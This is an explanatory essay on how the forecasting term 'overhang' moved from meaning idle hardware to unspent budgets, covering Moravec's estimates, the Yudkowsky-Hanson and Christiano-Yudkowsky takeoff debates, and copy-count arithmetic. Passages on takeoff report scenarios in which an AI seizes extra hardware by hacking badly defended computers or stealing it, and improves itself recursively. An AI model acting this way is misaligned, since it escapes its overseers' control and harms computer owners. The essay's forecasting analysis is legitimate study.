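# How the meaning of "overhang" shifted from hardware to spending after GPT-3

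## What is an overhang in AI forecasting?

In AI forecasting, an overhang is an unused stock of one input to AI progress, such as computing hardware or money, that developers can quickly put to work once a missing input arrives. Forecasters care about overhangs because developers could put a stock that took years to build into use within months, and AI systems would then improve much faster than their recent history suggests.

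Until about 2020, "overhang" usually described a situation in which there were plenty of computers but no software for powerful AI. After OpenAI presented its language model GPT-3 that year, many writers used the word to mean that developers already knew the method and lacked only the budget to apply it at full scale.

Every overhang claim has the same four parts: an idle stock, a missing piece that keeps it idle, an event that supplies the missing piece, and a jump in what AI can do, whose size depends on the size of the stock. Computer chess is a small example, visible only in hindsight. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, a supercomputer with 480 purpose-built chess chips, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. *Measuring hardware overhang*, a post from August 2020, describes 10,000 simulated matches using a much later chess program, Stockfish 8. The matches limited how many positions the program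 could search, to find the slowest machine on which it would still play at Kasparov's level. That machine was a desktop with a 100 MHz processor released in 1994, though the estimate is rough because the test did not cut memory down to 1994 levels. The idle stock in 1994 was every desktop computer of that kind, and the missing piece was a program not yet written. If Stockfish had been available that year, champion-level chess would have spread to ordinary desktops almost at once.

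Programmers improved chess software over many years, and each improvement ran on the hardware of its day. An accumulated stock leads to a jump only if the missing piece arrives all at once, or at least much faster than the stock built up.

### Compute, and what a dollar of it buys

Most overhang arguments are about compute, meaning computation as a resource. Training compute is the total computation used to create a model, and inference compute is the computation used to run the finished model. Researchers count both in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single addition, subtraction, multiplication or division, according to Our World in Data's *Computation used to train notable artificial intelligence systems, by domain* (2025). A larger unit, the petaflop/s-day, is the number of operations a machine performs in a day at 10¹⁵ operations per second, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

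GPT-3, a program that predicts the next fragment of a text, has 175 billion parameters, which are numbers adjusted during training. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) reported in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* that GPT-3 could pick up many tasks from a few examples typed into its input, with no further training.

"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" estimates GPT-3's training compute with arithmetic simple enough to redo by hand. For each token (a word or a piece of one), each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition, or two floating-point operations (FLOP). Training on the token, rather than only processing it, triples that to six. Multiplying six FLOP by 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens gives about 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP, or 3,640 petaflop/s-days.

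Running the model takes far less computation than training it. Generating a token takes two FLOP per parameter, so the computation that trained GPT-3 once could generate some 900 billion tokens. Brown and colleagues put the energy for 100 pages of output at about 0.4 kilowatt-hours, a few cents' worth. Anyone with the hardware to train such a model can therefore run many copies of it. Some writers have also called this mismatch an overhang, though AI Impacts, an AI forecasting research group, commented that this usage had become less common.

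How far a training budget goes depends on price-performance, the amount of computation one dollar buys, and algorithmic efficiency, the capability that a given amount of computation yields with the methods of the day. Both change over time. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) report in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that the price-performance of AI chips doubled roughly every two years between 2006 and 2021. Improvements in both cut the cost of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021.

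Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, isolated algorithmic progress by asking how much training computation later designs needed to match the accuracy of AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier. By 2019 they needed 44 times less, which means efficiency had doubled every 16 months. Newer estimates are higher. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives about 3x a year for algorithmic efficiency, compared with about 1.3x a year for hardware price-performance. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gets a similar 3x by taking the falling price of using openly available models and dividing out the falling price of hardware. This measures the cost of running models rather than training them, so the agreement is encouraging but not a true replication.

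### Effective compute

These quantities combine into one:

**E = S × P × A**

Here S is spending in dollars, P is price-performance in FLOP per dollar, and A is algorithmic efficiency as a multiple of its level in a chosen starting year. Their product, E, is effective compute, the amount of computation a developer would have needed to get the same result with the starting year's methods. Hernandez and Brown describe that comparison as scaling up the old models with more computation, parameters and data, and some tuning, but "nothing more clever than that".

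OpenAI found in *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* (2018) that the training compute of the largest AI experiments had grown 300,000-fold since 2012. Algorithmic efficiency had grown about 25-fold by 2018, so effective compute had grown about 7.5 million-fold. The 300,000-fold growth is itself the product of growth in spending (S) and growth in compute per dollar (P). If hardware improved at the original pace of Moore's law, doubling every two years, P grew 8-fold over those six years and S grew roughly 37,500-fold.

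Well before GPT-3, while "overhang" still meant missing software, most of the measured growth in effective compute already came from developers using more chips. The factor of 25 is probably too low, as Hernandez and Brown argue, because it leaves out whatever made AlexNet possible, which they thought might be worth another factor of 100 or more. Even with that included, S would still be the largest of the three.

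The formula simplifies in a few ways. A varies by task. Over three years, the efficiency of machine translation rose 61-fold, much faster than that of image recognition. S covers more than willingness to pay, because a developer with ten times the money also needs a way to make ten times as many chips work on one problem. The extra computation is also of little use without enough training data. Pilz and colleagues use a more general form, p = fₐ(fₕ(i)), in which fₕ turns an investment i into a number of operations and fₐ turns those operations into performance p. The product above is the special case in which every gain acts as a multiplier.

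Scaling laws link effective compute to results. A scaling law is a measured relationship between a model's prediction error and its size, data and training compute. The error of language models had fallen smoothly as developers increased the models' size by several orders of magnitude (factors of ten). That is why forecasters can hope to predict anything about a model 100 times larger than today's.

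### One jump, two causes

Training GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in cloud computing. A hypothetical developer starts with a similar model, trained for about $5 million at 6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per dollar. The developer's effective compute could then rise a hundredfold either because a researcher finds a better algorithm or because the developer gets a bigger budget.

| | S (dollars) | P (FLOP per dollar) | A | E |
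|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 5 million | 6 × 10¹⁶ | 1 | 3 × 10²³ |
| Better algorithm | 5 million | 6 × 10¹⁶ | 100 | 3 × 10²⁵ |
| Bigger budget | 500 million | 6 × 10¹⁶ | 1 | 3 × 10²⁵ |

According to the formula, the two resulting models are equally good, so you couldn't tell from test scores alone which change produced them. But the better algorithm lets anyone who learns it reproduce the original model for $50,000, and the developer needs no new chips. The bigger budget doesn't make the original model any cheaper, and the developer needs 100 times as much hardware or has to run the same hardware for 100 times as long.

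In a hardware overhang, there is plenty of computing power but nobody has the software for powerful AI, so progress jumps when somebody finds that software. In a spending overhang, developers already know the method but could spend far more on it than they do. Progress then jumps when one of them decides to spend the money.

"Hardware overhang" is an established term. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018) defines it as a situation in which enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists when the software for them is developed. "Spending overhang" is only a descriptive label. Writers in 2020 mostly said "AI overhang", or kept saying "hardware overhang" even when discussing budgets. The idea was already clear, though. The essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* called GPT-3 expensive by the standards of its field but "cheap by scientific/commercial/military/government budget standards",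 and concluded that developers could make models much larger.

The term's meaning never settled after that. *Taboo “compute overhang”* reports that its author asked some friends what "hardware overhang" meant and got several answers. The most common was that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists. The post calls this definition useless because very little hardware would be enough with good enough methods, so the claim is empty until someone specifies the methods. It suggests a replacement close to the spending sense, in which an overhang exists to the extent that developers could quickly scale up the largest training runs. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, from 2023, adopts much the same definition and proposes measuring the gap in orders of magnitude of training compute. It also allows for an overhang that arises when a government caps training runs and later lifts the cap. The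 hardware sense is still in use. *Isn’t it important to race ahead because of “hardware overhang”?*, published by If Anyone Builds It in 2025, takes the phrase to mean a large backlog of computing hardware available for AI to use.

### What "sudden" can mean

Overhang arguments predict sudden progress, and people use "sudden" for at least three different things.

One is speed in calendar time. This is what "fast" and "slow" ought to mean when forecasters discuss takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far beyond it. A takeoff that lasts a few days is fast, and one that lasts several decades is slow. In practice, people use the words inconsistently. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* collects rival definitions because its author kept meeting people who argued for a fast or slow takeoff but, when pressed, meant something unexpected by it.

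Another measure is the size of the gain compared with the previous trend, which matters more here than the elapsed time. If algorithmic efficiency grows 3x a year, it improves by a factor of 100 in a little over four years without any overhang. Price-performance growing at 1.3x a year would take more than seventeen years to improve as much. The better algorithm in the table would therefore be ordinary progress if its hundredfold gain came gradually over four years, but about three years ahead of the trend if it came in one year.

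Choosing the baseline and the measure takes some judgment. OpenAI found that the computation behind notable AI results doubled about every two years from 1959 to 2012 and every 3.4 months after that, so growth in 2017 far exceeded the older trend but fit the newer one. Pilz and colleagues distinguish a model's performance, meaning an objective measure such as its error in predicting the next word, from its capabilities, meaning the problems it can solve in the world. Performance tends to improve continuously, while a capability such as solving coding problems may appear abruptly, so the same model can be on trend by one measure and far off it by the other.

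A takeoff can be fast without breaking from earlier trends. The paper *slow takeoff is a terrible term for maybe even faster* objects to calling a smooth takeoff "slow". In a smooth takeoff, AI systems help to build better AI systems throughout, whereas a sharp break suggests that nobody seriously applied AI to AI development until near the end. The author weakly expects the smooth path to reach the same point sooner.

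The remaining meaning is surprise, which depends on observers as much as on the technology. When Hernandez and Brown showed colleagues their 44-fold efficiency gain, most found it surprisingly high, although it had built up at a fairly regular pace over seven years in which anyone could have counted the operations. Conversely, a company that announces a hundredfold larger training run two years ahead and then carries it out may break every trend on the chart without surprising anyone who read the announcement.

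## Where did the idea of a hardware overhang come from?

The idea of a hardware overhang is older than the term. Calling hardware idle requires an estimate of how much of it human-level AI would need, and several people who later wrote about overhangs started from an estimate by the roboticist Hans Moravec.

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, began with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because engineers had already written robot-vision programs that do a similar job. The retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, roughly ten times a second. A program needs about 100 computer instructions for each detection, so matching a retina takes

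**100 × 1,000,000 × 10 = 10⁹ instructions per second**

or 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second). The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina. Multiplying the two gives 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions per second.

That last multiplication is the shakiest step because it assumes that the whole brain does the same kind of work as the retina, and that programmers will someday write code for reasoning or language that is as efficient as their code for finding edges. Moravec acknowledged part of this, noting that the figure is for very efficient programs that reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons do together. It allows only 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron, which is probably too few to simulate a real one.

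Moravec thought chess supported the estimate. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second, and an ordinary chess program uses about 16,000 instructions per position, so at chess Deep Blue was equivalent to a computer running at roughly 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of the figure for a brain. If Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, the near-even match was about what the estimate implied. But Moravec had no separate measurement of that fraction and only called it plausible, so the agreement is only weak evidence for the estimate.

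Moravec expected computers with 100 million MIPS to cost about $1,000 in the 2020s and to be in people's homes before 2030. He used that price because human-like machines would make economic sense only once they cost less than humans.

### A budget argument from 1998

The most powerful experimental supercomputers of 1998 were much closer to the power of a human brain. They could do a few million MIPS and cost tens of millions of dollars. Moravec estimated that they were within a factor of 100 of a brain, and that their successors ten years later would be more than powerful enough. He still didn't expect anyone to use them to build an artificial human, because humans were plentiful and inexpensive, and supercomputers were needed for physical simulations that no cheaper machine could handle. Moravec wrote that "AI research must wait for the power to become more affordable."

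Moravec's argument, made 22 years before GPT-3, was about budgets. In the formula E = S × P × A, he held spending (S) at about $1,000 per machine and let price-performance (P) rise. For a $1,000 machine to match a $20 million one, price-performance has to improve 20,000-fold, which takes a little over 14 doublings. Moravec put the doubling time at 18 months in the 1980s and about 12 months in the late 1990s, so the wait would last between 14 and 21 years. Supercomputers were due to reach the level of the brain in 2008, so $1,000 machines would follow between 2022 and 2029, which fits the forecast for cheap machines. This wait came from what people would pay, so a buyer willing to pay supercomputer prices could have avoided it.

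Moravec argued that AI performance tends to improve as quickly as researchers get faster hardware, and compared the process to water slowly flooding a landscape. Unlike many writers after GPT-3, he did not claim that developers already knew the method. He also thought it sensible not to spend $20 million on a single artificial human.

Another passage in the same paper makes that sum less convincing. Moravec expected big computers at the factory, perhaps with 1,000 times the power of a robot's own processor, to learn from large sets of training data. The manufacturer would then copy the finished software into any number of robots. A supercomputer used this way produces software for many machines, so its price shouldn't be charged to one artificial human. The budget objection is sound for inference compute, because every copy needs hardware to run on, but much weaker for training compute, which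 a developer pays for once.

### Thirty years at one MIPS

Moravec also traced the computing power available to AI researchers. From 1960 to 1990, computers in general became about 100,000 times more powerful, while the typical AI program kept running at around 1 MIPS.

| Period | Typical machine in AI research | Approximate cost | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960s | PDP-1 and PDP-6 | A few million dollars | A good fraction of 1 MIPS |
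| Early 1980s | VAX | $100,000 | 1 MIPS |
| Mid-1980s | Sun-3 workstation | $10,000 | 1 MIPS |
| 1990 | Low-end personal computer | $1,000 | 1 MIPS |

The computing power a dollar could buy rose by a factor of a few thousand over these years, but the cost of the machine behind each program fell by about as much, so the power available to each program stayed about the same. Military support for research shrank at the end of the Vietnam War. Funding recovered somewhat in the early 1980s, but by then more groups were sharing it. Moravec also blamed habit and a lingering opinion that the early machines should have been powerful enough.

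Chess was an exception to the freeze. IBM, Control Data, AT&T, Cray and Intel sponsored chess programs for the publicity, often providing time on their best computers. In forty years, chess programs went from atrocious play to beating the world champion. Moravec credited a handful of good ideas, stored openings and endings, careful tuning, and especially a ten-million-fold increase in the number of move sequences the machines could explore. This suggests that a lack of money was holding back the rest of AI, but it doesn't prove it. Chess rewards search speed more than most tasks do, and nobody knows whether translation programs would have gained as much from the supercomputers of 1975.

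Once a computer cost $1,000, there was little reason to buy a cheaper one, so further gains in price-performance went into speed. An individual AI program had 30 MIPS by 1994 and 500 by 1998. Programs began to read text, recognize speech and drive vehicles across the country. AI researchers were by then benefiting from the growth of computing, but they had not made up for the growth they had missed earlier, and 500 MIPS was still several thousand times less than the best supercomputers could do.

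The same history suggests that software and hardware are not entirely separate inputs. At 10 MIPS, programs that read printed text relied on hand-coded rules for the parts of each letter. Above 100 MIPS, some programs could learn unusual typefaces from examples. Moravec thought this pattern was general, with finely hand-crafted code suiting small machines and learning suiting larger ones. If so, researchers may lack a method partly because they have never had a computer big enough to try it on. In that case, a large stock of hardware can build up ahead of the software only if AI researchers can't use it, for example because it costs too much.

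### The word appears

In late 2008 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued on the blog Overcoming Bias about whether a single AI project could improve its system quickly enough to leave the rest of the world behind. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2013) later published the exchange as a book. The word "overhang" appears in the comments on *Total Nano Domination*, one of Yudkowsky's posts in the debate, from November 2008.

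Most of the post is about nanotechnology, machines that build things atom by atom. Towards the end, Yudkowsky imagines several teams racing to make a working upload, a human mind copied into a computer. If the teams already have advanced nanocomputers, the first upload might think at ten thousand times human speed, and a one-day lead could be decisive. If computers are still slow, the first upload might think at a hundredth of human speed, and its team would gain no special advantage. The software is equally good in both cases, and the millionfold difference in speed comes from the hardware available when the software arrives.

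When Hanson asked in the comments whether this was finally the heart of the argument, Yudkowsky replied with a preview of the case for AI, writing that "there is an overhang of hardware capability we don't understand how to use". In another comment, he described the slow version of the upload story as one with "no hardware overhang". He didn't define the phrase or present it as new, so some readers may have known it already, and earlier uses may well exist.

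A commenter under the same post thought IBM's Roadrunner supercomputer already matched average estimates of the brain's computing power, and that software was the remaining problem. Moravec had forecast roughly that level of computing power for the supercomputers of 2008, but unlike him, the commenter did not expect software to keep pace.

On December 2 Yudkowsky set out the full argument as it applied to AI and broadened the meaning of "overhang". An AI that was improving slowly on a thousand processors might suddenly gain much more hardware by renting a larger cluster or breaking into badly defended computers across the internet. Yudkowsky suspected a subtler overhang in the speed of single processors. A chip of the time ran through 2 billion cycles a second, whereas a neuron fires perhaps 100 times a second. A well-designed program might therefore think much faster than a person, even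 on a cluster with less total computing power than a brain. One reader objected that the brain's billions of slow units do real work in parallel, which a higher clock speed wouldn't replace. This is a serious objection to any estimate based on speed alone, and it can't be resolved with a total in MIPS like Moravec's. For the last example, Yudkowsky applied the word outside computing, to experimental data that humans had gathered but failed to use efficiently.

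### The definitions settle, more or less

Two years later, *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) used the phrase in a more orderly argument. The paper took up a forecast by Moravec and others that processing power beyond that of the human brain will be cheap within several decades, that the software will probably follow within two more, and that human-level AI will therefore probably exist before 2060. Sandberg summarized their conference talk in a blog post, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010). Critics of the forecast usually attack the step from hardware to software, since having a fast computer doesn't mean knowing how to program it.

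Sandberg took that criticism seriously and asked what would follow from it. If AI depends on rare insights and on experiments that researchers must do one after another, hiring wouldn't help much, because 10,000 people probably can't do in one year what 1,000 could do in ten. Meanwhile, hardware would keep improving past the human level. When the software finally worked, its owners would have a "hardware overhang" and could immediately run many copies of it, or faster or bigger versions, so AI that came late would also come more abruptly. Yudkowsky had asserted in 2008 that hardware was ahead of AI theory, and Sandberg also explained how it could stay ahead for a long time.

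Sotala's *From Mostly Harmless to Civilization-Threatening* (2010), presented at the same conference, made the same point without using the word "overhang". It argued that the more advanced hardware is when digital minds first appear, the greater their advantage over humans will be.

The size of the overhang in Sotala's calculation depends heavily on the estimate of the brain's computing power. Sotala cites Moravec for an estimate of about 10¹¹ operations a second, but Moravec's 1998 paper gives 10¹⁴. Folding@home, a project that pooled volunteers' computers for scientific calculations, could reach around 10¹⁵ floating-point operations a second in 2010. If one such operation counts as one instruction, that was enough for 10,000 brains by Sotala's figure but only ten by Moravec's. The best personal computers of the time, at about 10¹¹, were equivalent to one brain by Sotala's figure and a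 thousandth of one by Moravec's.

The discrepancy also affects Sandberg's evidence that software was the main obstacle. Sandberg noted that hardware capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970 without a comparable improvement in machine intelligence. By Moravec's account, AI programs received almost none of that growth for the first twenty years. They received much more after 1990, but if Moravec's brain estimate is right, even a top personal computer in 2010 was still a thousand times too weak. Someone who believed that hardware was the bottleneck could therefore accept all of Sandberg's figures and still say that nobody had tried AI on enough of it, so the record up to 2010 didn't settle whether hardware or software was the main obstacle.

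Salamon (2011), at the Singularity Institute (now MIRI), used economics to explain how many copies of a new AI its owners would run. Designing the first AI takes research, but making another only requires copying software, so the population of digital minds can grow to fill the available hardware. If their owners pay for the hardware, growth stops when a new AI would produce less than its computation costs. This limit wouldn't apply to hacked hardware. Moravec dismissed supercomputers on the basis of the same comparison, since one human's worth of work doesn't justify a $20 million machine but easily justifies a $1,000 one.

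Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014), in *Why We Need Friendly AI*, called the idea "computing overhang" and described a scenario in which computing power keeps doubling while the algorithms for general intelligence prove extremely hard to find. When someone does find them, there are "tremendous amounts of cheap computing power" on which to run human-level AIs. Copies could soon outnumber people, and might think thousands or millions of times faster. Running them faster would mean running fewer, though, since hardware that can run a billion AIs at human speed can run only a million at a thousand times that speed.

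Muehlhauser and Bostrom listed computing overhang separately from recursive self-improvement, in which an AI redesigns itself and then uses its greater ability to do so again. Participants in the 2008 debate had mixed the two together. Separating them makes it clear that an AI could spread very quickly over existing hardware even if it never improved its own design.

Bostrom also used "hardware overhang" in the book *Superintelligence*, published the same year, for one of the ways takeoff could be abrupt. In *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading group's discussion of the book's chapter on takeoff speed, participants considered why an AI wouldn't already have used up any useful spare resources before it reached human level. The suggested answer was that an AI may gain the ability to use a resource suddenly. A system that can't read gets nothing from a library, but it could get a great deal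 from one soon after learning to read. This answer works for text but is less obviously right for computing power, which even fairly crude programs can often put to some use, as Moravec's chess machines did.

The 2018 definition from AI Impacts has the same core as Muehlhauser and Bostrom's, but it adds a condition that earlier writers mostly left unstated, that someone has to divert the hardware to AI from other uses. AI Impacts also described the opposite case, in which the software comes before the hardware is cheap. The first powerful AI systems would then be very expensive and remain rare for a while. Moravec's artificial human on a supercomputer would have been one of them.

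### When the overhang is in the algorithms

Editors at LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, gave the term a different meaning in their wiki entry *Computing overhang*. They defined it as a situation in which new algorithms can exploit existing computing power far more efficiently than before. The entry cites a 2012 chapter by Muehlhauser and Salamon, "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import", so the editors probably meant to explain the established idea, not replace it. For Muehlhauser and Bostrom, however, unused computing power builds up because computers improve while the right program is missing. In the wiki's sense, an overhang could exist even if computers had stopped improving, because today's programs waste much of the power they already have.

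The editors argued that a hardware overhang might already exist, even though estimates at the time put the computing power needed to fully emulate a human brain at least a decade away. Evolution didn't shape the brain to run efficiently on a computer, so a better algorithm might need only a small fraction of the hardware already available. This is a fair objection to using the brain as a fixed target, but it also makes overhangs very easy to find, because programmers can eventually improve almost any program.

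The entry cites as evidence a 2010 report by the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. It describes a benchmark production-planning problem that could be solved 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988, in one minute instead of 82 years. Better hardware accounted for a factor of roughly 1,000 and better algorithms for a factor of roughly 43,000.

On this problem, the computers of 1988 did have an enormous overhang in the wiki's sense. With the algorithms of 2003, they might have found the answer tens of thousands of times faster, if the newer methods ran equally well on old machines. But the figures cover only the beginning and end of a fifteen-year period, so we can't tell from them whether there was ever a jump. Spread evenly, the algorithmic gain is one doubling about every 12 months, compared with one every 18 months for the hardware. That is a little faster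 than the 16-month doubling that Hernandez and Brown later measured in image recognition, and it is equally compatible with steady progress. Production planning is also very different from general intelligence, so the factor of 43,000 can't be used to estimate how much computing power AI programs were wasting.

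## Why would a hardware overhang make powerful AI arrive suddenly?

Shulman and Sandberg expected AI to arrive abruptly if it came late, because hardware would by then have advanced much further than software. They also argued that if AI came early, there might be little or no spare hardware.

### Early and gradual, or late and sharp

*Why early singularities are softer*, Sandberg's account of the argument, assumes that an AI's effective intelligence is proportional to the amount of fast hardware it has. If so, the speed of takeoff depends on how much hardware is free when the first human-level AI starts working, which in turn depends on what had been holding researchers back.

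If researchers had been waiting for hardware, they would already have a fair idea of how to write the program, and they would run it as soon as they could afford a machine just big enough. Sandberg imagined a project using the future counterpart of Google's servers or of Sequoia, an IBM supercomputer then in development. The first human-level AI would take up nearly the whole machine, leaving little computing power for another. Its owners would need more hardware to get more AI, so growth would at first be only about as fast as Moore's law.

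If AI developers have been waiting for software rather than hardware, the first human-level AI needs only a small part of their computing power, and they can use the rest immediately.

Sandberg concluded that optimists about software should expect an early, gradual takeoff, while pessimists should expect a late, sharp one. He thought it was hard to argue coherently for a takeoff that is both late and gradual.

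"Late" has to mean late relative to the hardware AI needs. AI that is late only by the calendar could still arrive smoothly. Someone who thinks human-level AI needs a million times more computation than Moravec estimated could expect it in 2060 and still expect it to need all of the largest computer available then. Chips might also stop improving soon after they reach the required level, in which case waiting longer wouldn't add to the surplus.

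Sandberg considered a sharp takeoff the more dangerous kind. After decades of disappointing results, few people would be prepared for a breakthrough, and the first project to succeed would have a large advantage and a reason to cut corners on safety. He saw little promise in keeping the surplus small by finding the software sooner or slowing Moore's law. If the software problems were easy, somebody would have solved them already, and "who would want to slow down Moore's law?" Another possibility was to speed up work on brain emulation, which might depend more on hardware, but neuroscience could turn out to be a similar bottleneck.

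### Counting the copies

A simple formula gives the size of the surplus:

**copies = 2^(delay ÷ doubling time)**

The delay is the number of years between when the largest affordable machine could first run one human-level AI and when the software arrives. The doubling time is how long it takes for the same money to buy twice as much computing power. With a delay of 20 years and a doubling time of two years, computing power doubles ten times, so the largest affordable machine can run 2¹⁰ = 1,024 copies of the AI when the software arrives. With no delay, it can run only one.

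| Delay | Doubling every year | Every 18 months | Every 2 years | Every 2.6 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 years | 32 | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| 10 years | 1,024 | about 100 | 32 | 14 |
| 20 years | about 1 million | about 10,000 | 1,024 | 190 |

Moravec estimated a doubling every year for the late 1990s, while the recent estimate of 1.3x a year for price-performance implies a doubling every 2.6 years. A 20-year delay would therefore allow a million copies at the faster pace and 190 at the slower one. Because the doubling time is in the exponent, a small error in it produces a large error in the estimated overhang.

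The late world ends up with no more AI than the early one. In the early world, where the software is ready from the start, the project has one copy in year 0, two in year 2, four in year 4 and 1,024 in year 20. In the late world, it has none until year 20 and then 1,024. Apart from anything the early AIs might have done to speed things up, the two worlds are the same from then on. But people in the late world have missed twenty years of living with a few expensive AIs, during which they might have learned how the systems behave and what to do about them.

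The formula also assumes a fixed budget and counts only the project's own machine, although other people's computers matter in both cases. A project whose first AI fills its machine could still buy or rent another if the AI earned enough to pay for it, so a hardware-limited takeoff could be somewhat faster than Moore's law.

### More copies, faster copies or a larger system

The simplest way to use a thousandfold surplus is to run more copies of the AI. Installing finished software on another processor requires no new ideas, only enough memory for each copy. But extra copies only help with work that many separate workers can share. This is a problem for Sandberg's argument, because he expected a long delay on the grounds that AI research doesn't go much faster with more researchers, and the same would be true of a thousand artificial ones. The surplus would quickly supply the world with cheap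 accountants and translators, but it would do less for AI research, which is where an intelligence explosion is supposed to come from.

Faster copies would partly avoid this problem. A researcher who thinks 1,024 times as fast goes through the same steps in the same order, but finishes twenty years of thinking in about a week. But most of the surplus is likely to consist of additional processors, so the program has to divide each thought among them. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in December 2018, points out that many algorithms don't divide well and that writing a version that does can take a long time. If even 1% of the steps have to run one after another, 1,024 processors make the program only about 91 times faster. Faster thinking also doesn't speed up experiments on physical systems.

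The remaining option is to build one larger system and hope that it is smarter. The usual evidence is that humans have much larger brains than chimpanzees and can do much more with them. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* considers this a weak reason to expect a jump. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly the breadth of human ability.) If extra hardware brought such large gains, developers would probably have been using enormous amounts of it well before their systems reached human level. Also, if the system learned its abilities from data, its owners can't simply enlarge it. They would probably have to train a bigger one, which takes time.

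Sandberg's premise that effective intelligence is proportional to hardware is most plausible when the hardware runs copies doing separate jobs. For the other two uses, whether it holds depends on facts about the software that nobody could have known in 2010.

### Would anyone leave the hardware idle?

In 2014 a member of the online reading group for Bostrom's *Superintelligence* objected that hardware overhangs were probably used up already and were in any case one-off events.

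A hardware surplus can be used up only once. After the owners have filled their 1,024 places, growth falls back to the pace of new hardware, unless the AIs have improved their own software in the meantime. This is a good reason to doubt that an overhang alone could sustain explosive growth, but it gives little reason to doubt a sudden arrival, which only has to happen once.

The claim that the surplus was already gone turned out to be wrong. Most of the growth in training compute up to 2018 came from using more chips, so developers clearly still had a lot of hardware left to use in 2014. But they put it to use in many steps over several years, not all at once after somebody found a missing program. The objector may therefore have been right to doubt that powerful AI would arrive suddenly.

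*Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* raises the related objection that anyone working on a promising AI would already be running it on about as much hardware as they could get. Bostrom's scenario therefore requires researchers who are content to "leave money on the table", developing the system for years on primitive machines and then scaling it up enormously just when it needs almost no further work.

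AI researchers did leave most of the growth in computing power unused during Moravec's thirty years at 1 MIPS, but few people with money thought their programs were promising. The objection is about promising research, such as chess, where sponsors could see the point and programmers got some of the best machines available. Both cases fit the rule that hardware stays idle for as long as nobody expects much from the software. An overhang would therefore cause a jump only if a program went from unpromising to human-level too quickly for its developers to buy more computers in between.

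Another participant in the reading group suggested that a human-level AI could earn money for hardware, or steal it. That might help a few people working in a basement, but it would matter much less to a large government project, which could have bought the hardware beforehand.

A better reply doesn't depend on idle machines. Training an AI takes much more computation than running it, and searching for a good design takes more still. A project could therefore use every processor it has until the day it succeeds, then use the same processors to run many copies. AI Impacts also rejects this version, this time because the copies have to replace something.

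### A slightly worse AI comes first

When a company releases a new audio player, it can put copies on millions of machines almost immediately. This changes little because those machines already have an audio player that is only a little worse. AI Impacts argues that the same goes for AI. Copying can amplify a jump that something else caused, but it's hard to see how copying could cause one.

A little arithmetic makes the point clearer. Suppose there is enough hardware for N copies, each doing an amount of useful work q. Before the new version arrives, the old one does N × q₀. Afterwards the new one does N × q₁. The improvement is

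**(N × q₁) ÷ (N × q₀) = q₁ ÷ q₀**

and N has dropped out. If the new AI is 10% better than the old one, total output rises by 10%, whether there are ten copies or ten million. The absolute gain is larger with more hardware, but so was the output before it. Only when the old version was close to useless, so that q₀ is close to zero, does the whole stock of hardware come into play at once.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano had made the general case for continuity in a 2018 essay, "Takeoff speeds". He argued that before anybody builds an incredibly intelligent AI, somebody will probably build a slightly worse one, and that the slightly worse one will already transform the world. In the economic version of his argument, if a developer can raise some sum to train an AI capable of taking over the world, then six months earlier it would almost certainly have been worthwhile for somebody to raise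 half as much for an AI that could only transform the world, and to collect the profits for six months. Yudkowsky later answered the essay passage by passage in a discussion published as Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021).

Christiano also proposed a test for slow takeoff: world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even a slow takeoff would be very fast, since world output currently takes about 25 years to double, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a summary of the debate. The summary also reports that Christiano gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three.

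Continuity is also a problem for the delay in the formula. If more computation can make up for the faults of a slightly worse program, researchers can run that program on the largest machine in the world instead of waiting for a better program. Human-level AI then arrives earlier, in an expensive and inefficient form, and uses the machine's full capacity, as it would if hardware were the limit. An overhang can build up only if no affordable amount of hardware makes up for what the software lacks.

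Yudkowsky didn't deny that worse versions come first. The disagreement was over whether a slightly worse version has a slightly smaller effect. One of Yudkowsky's examples was a nuclear reactor, in which each fission releases neutrons that can cause more fissions. If each fission causes an average of 0.999 more, the reaction dies out, and if it causes 1.001, the reaction grows. A reaction that starts with 1,000 fissions has practically none after 10,000 rounds in the first case and about 22 million in the second. Yet the two reactors are almost identical, and an engineer could have built the worse one an hour earlier.

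This is a sound objection to inferring similar effects from similar designs. But the reactor behaves as it does because its output feeds back into its input, so the analogy holds for AI only if AI systems improve AI systems strongly enough. This recursive self-improvement doesn't require spare hardware, and it is far from settled. Thorstad (2024) argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that defenders of the hypothesis have not adequately supported their assumptions about growth. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) finds that truly runaway growth is harder to reach than recent economic models suggest, and that a lot depends on how long each cycle of the feedback loop takes.

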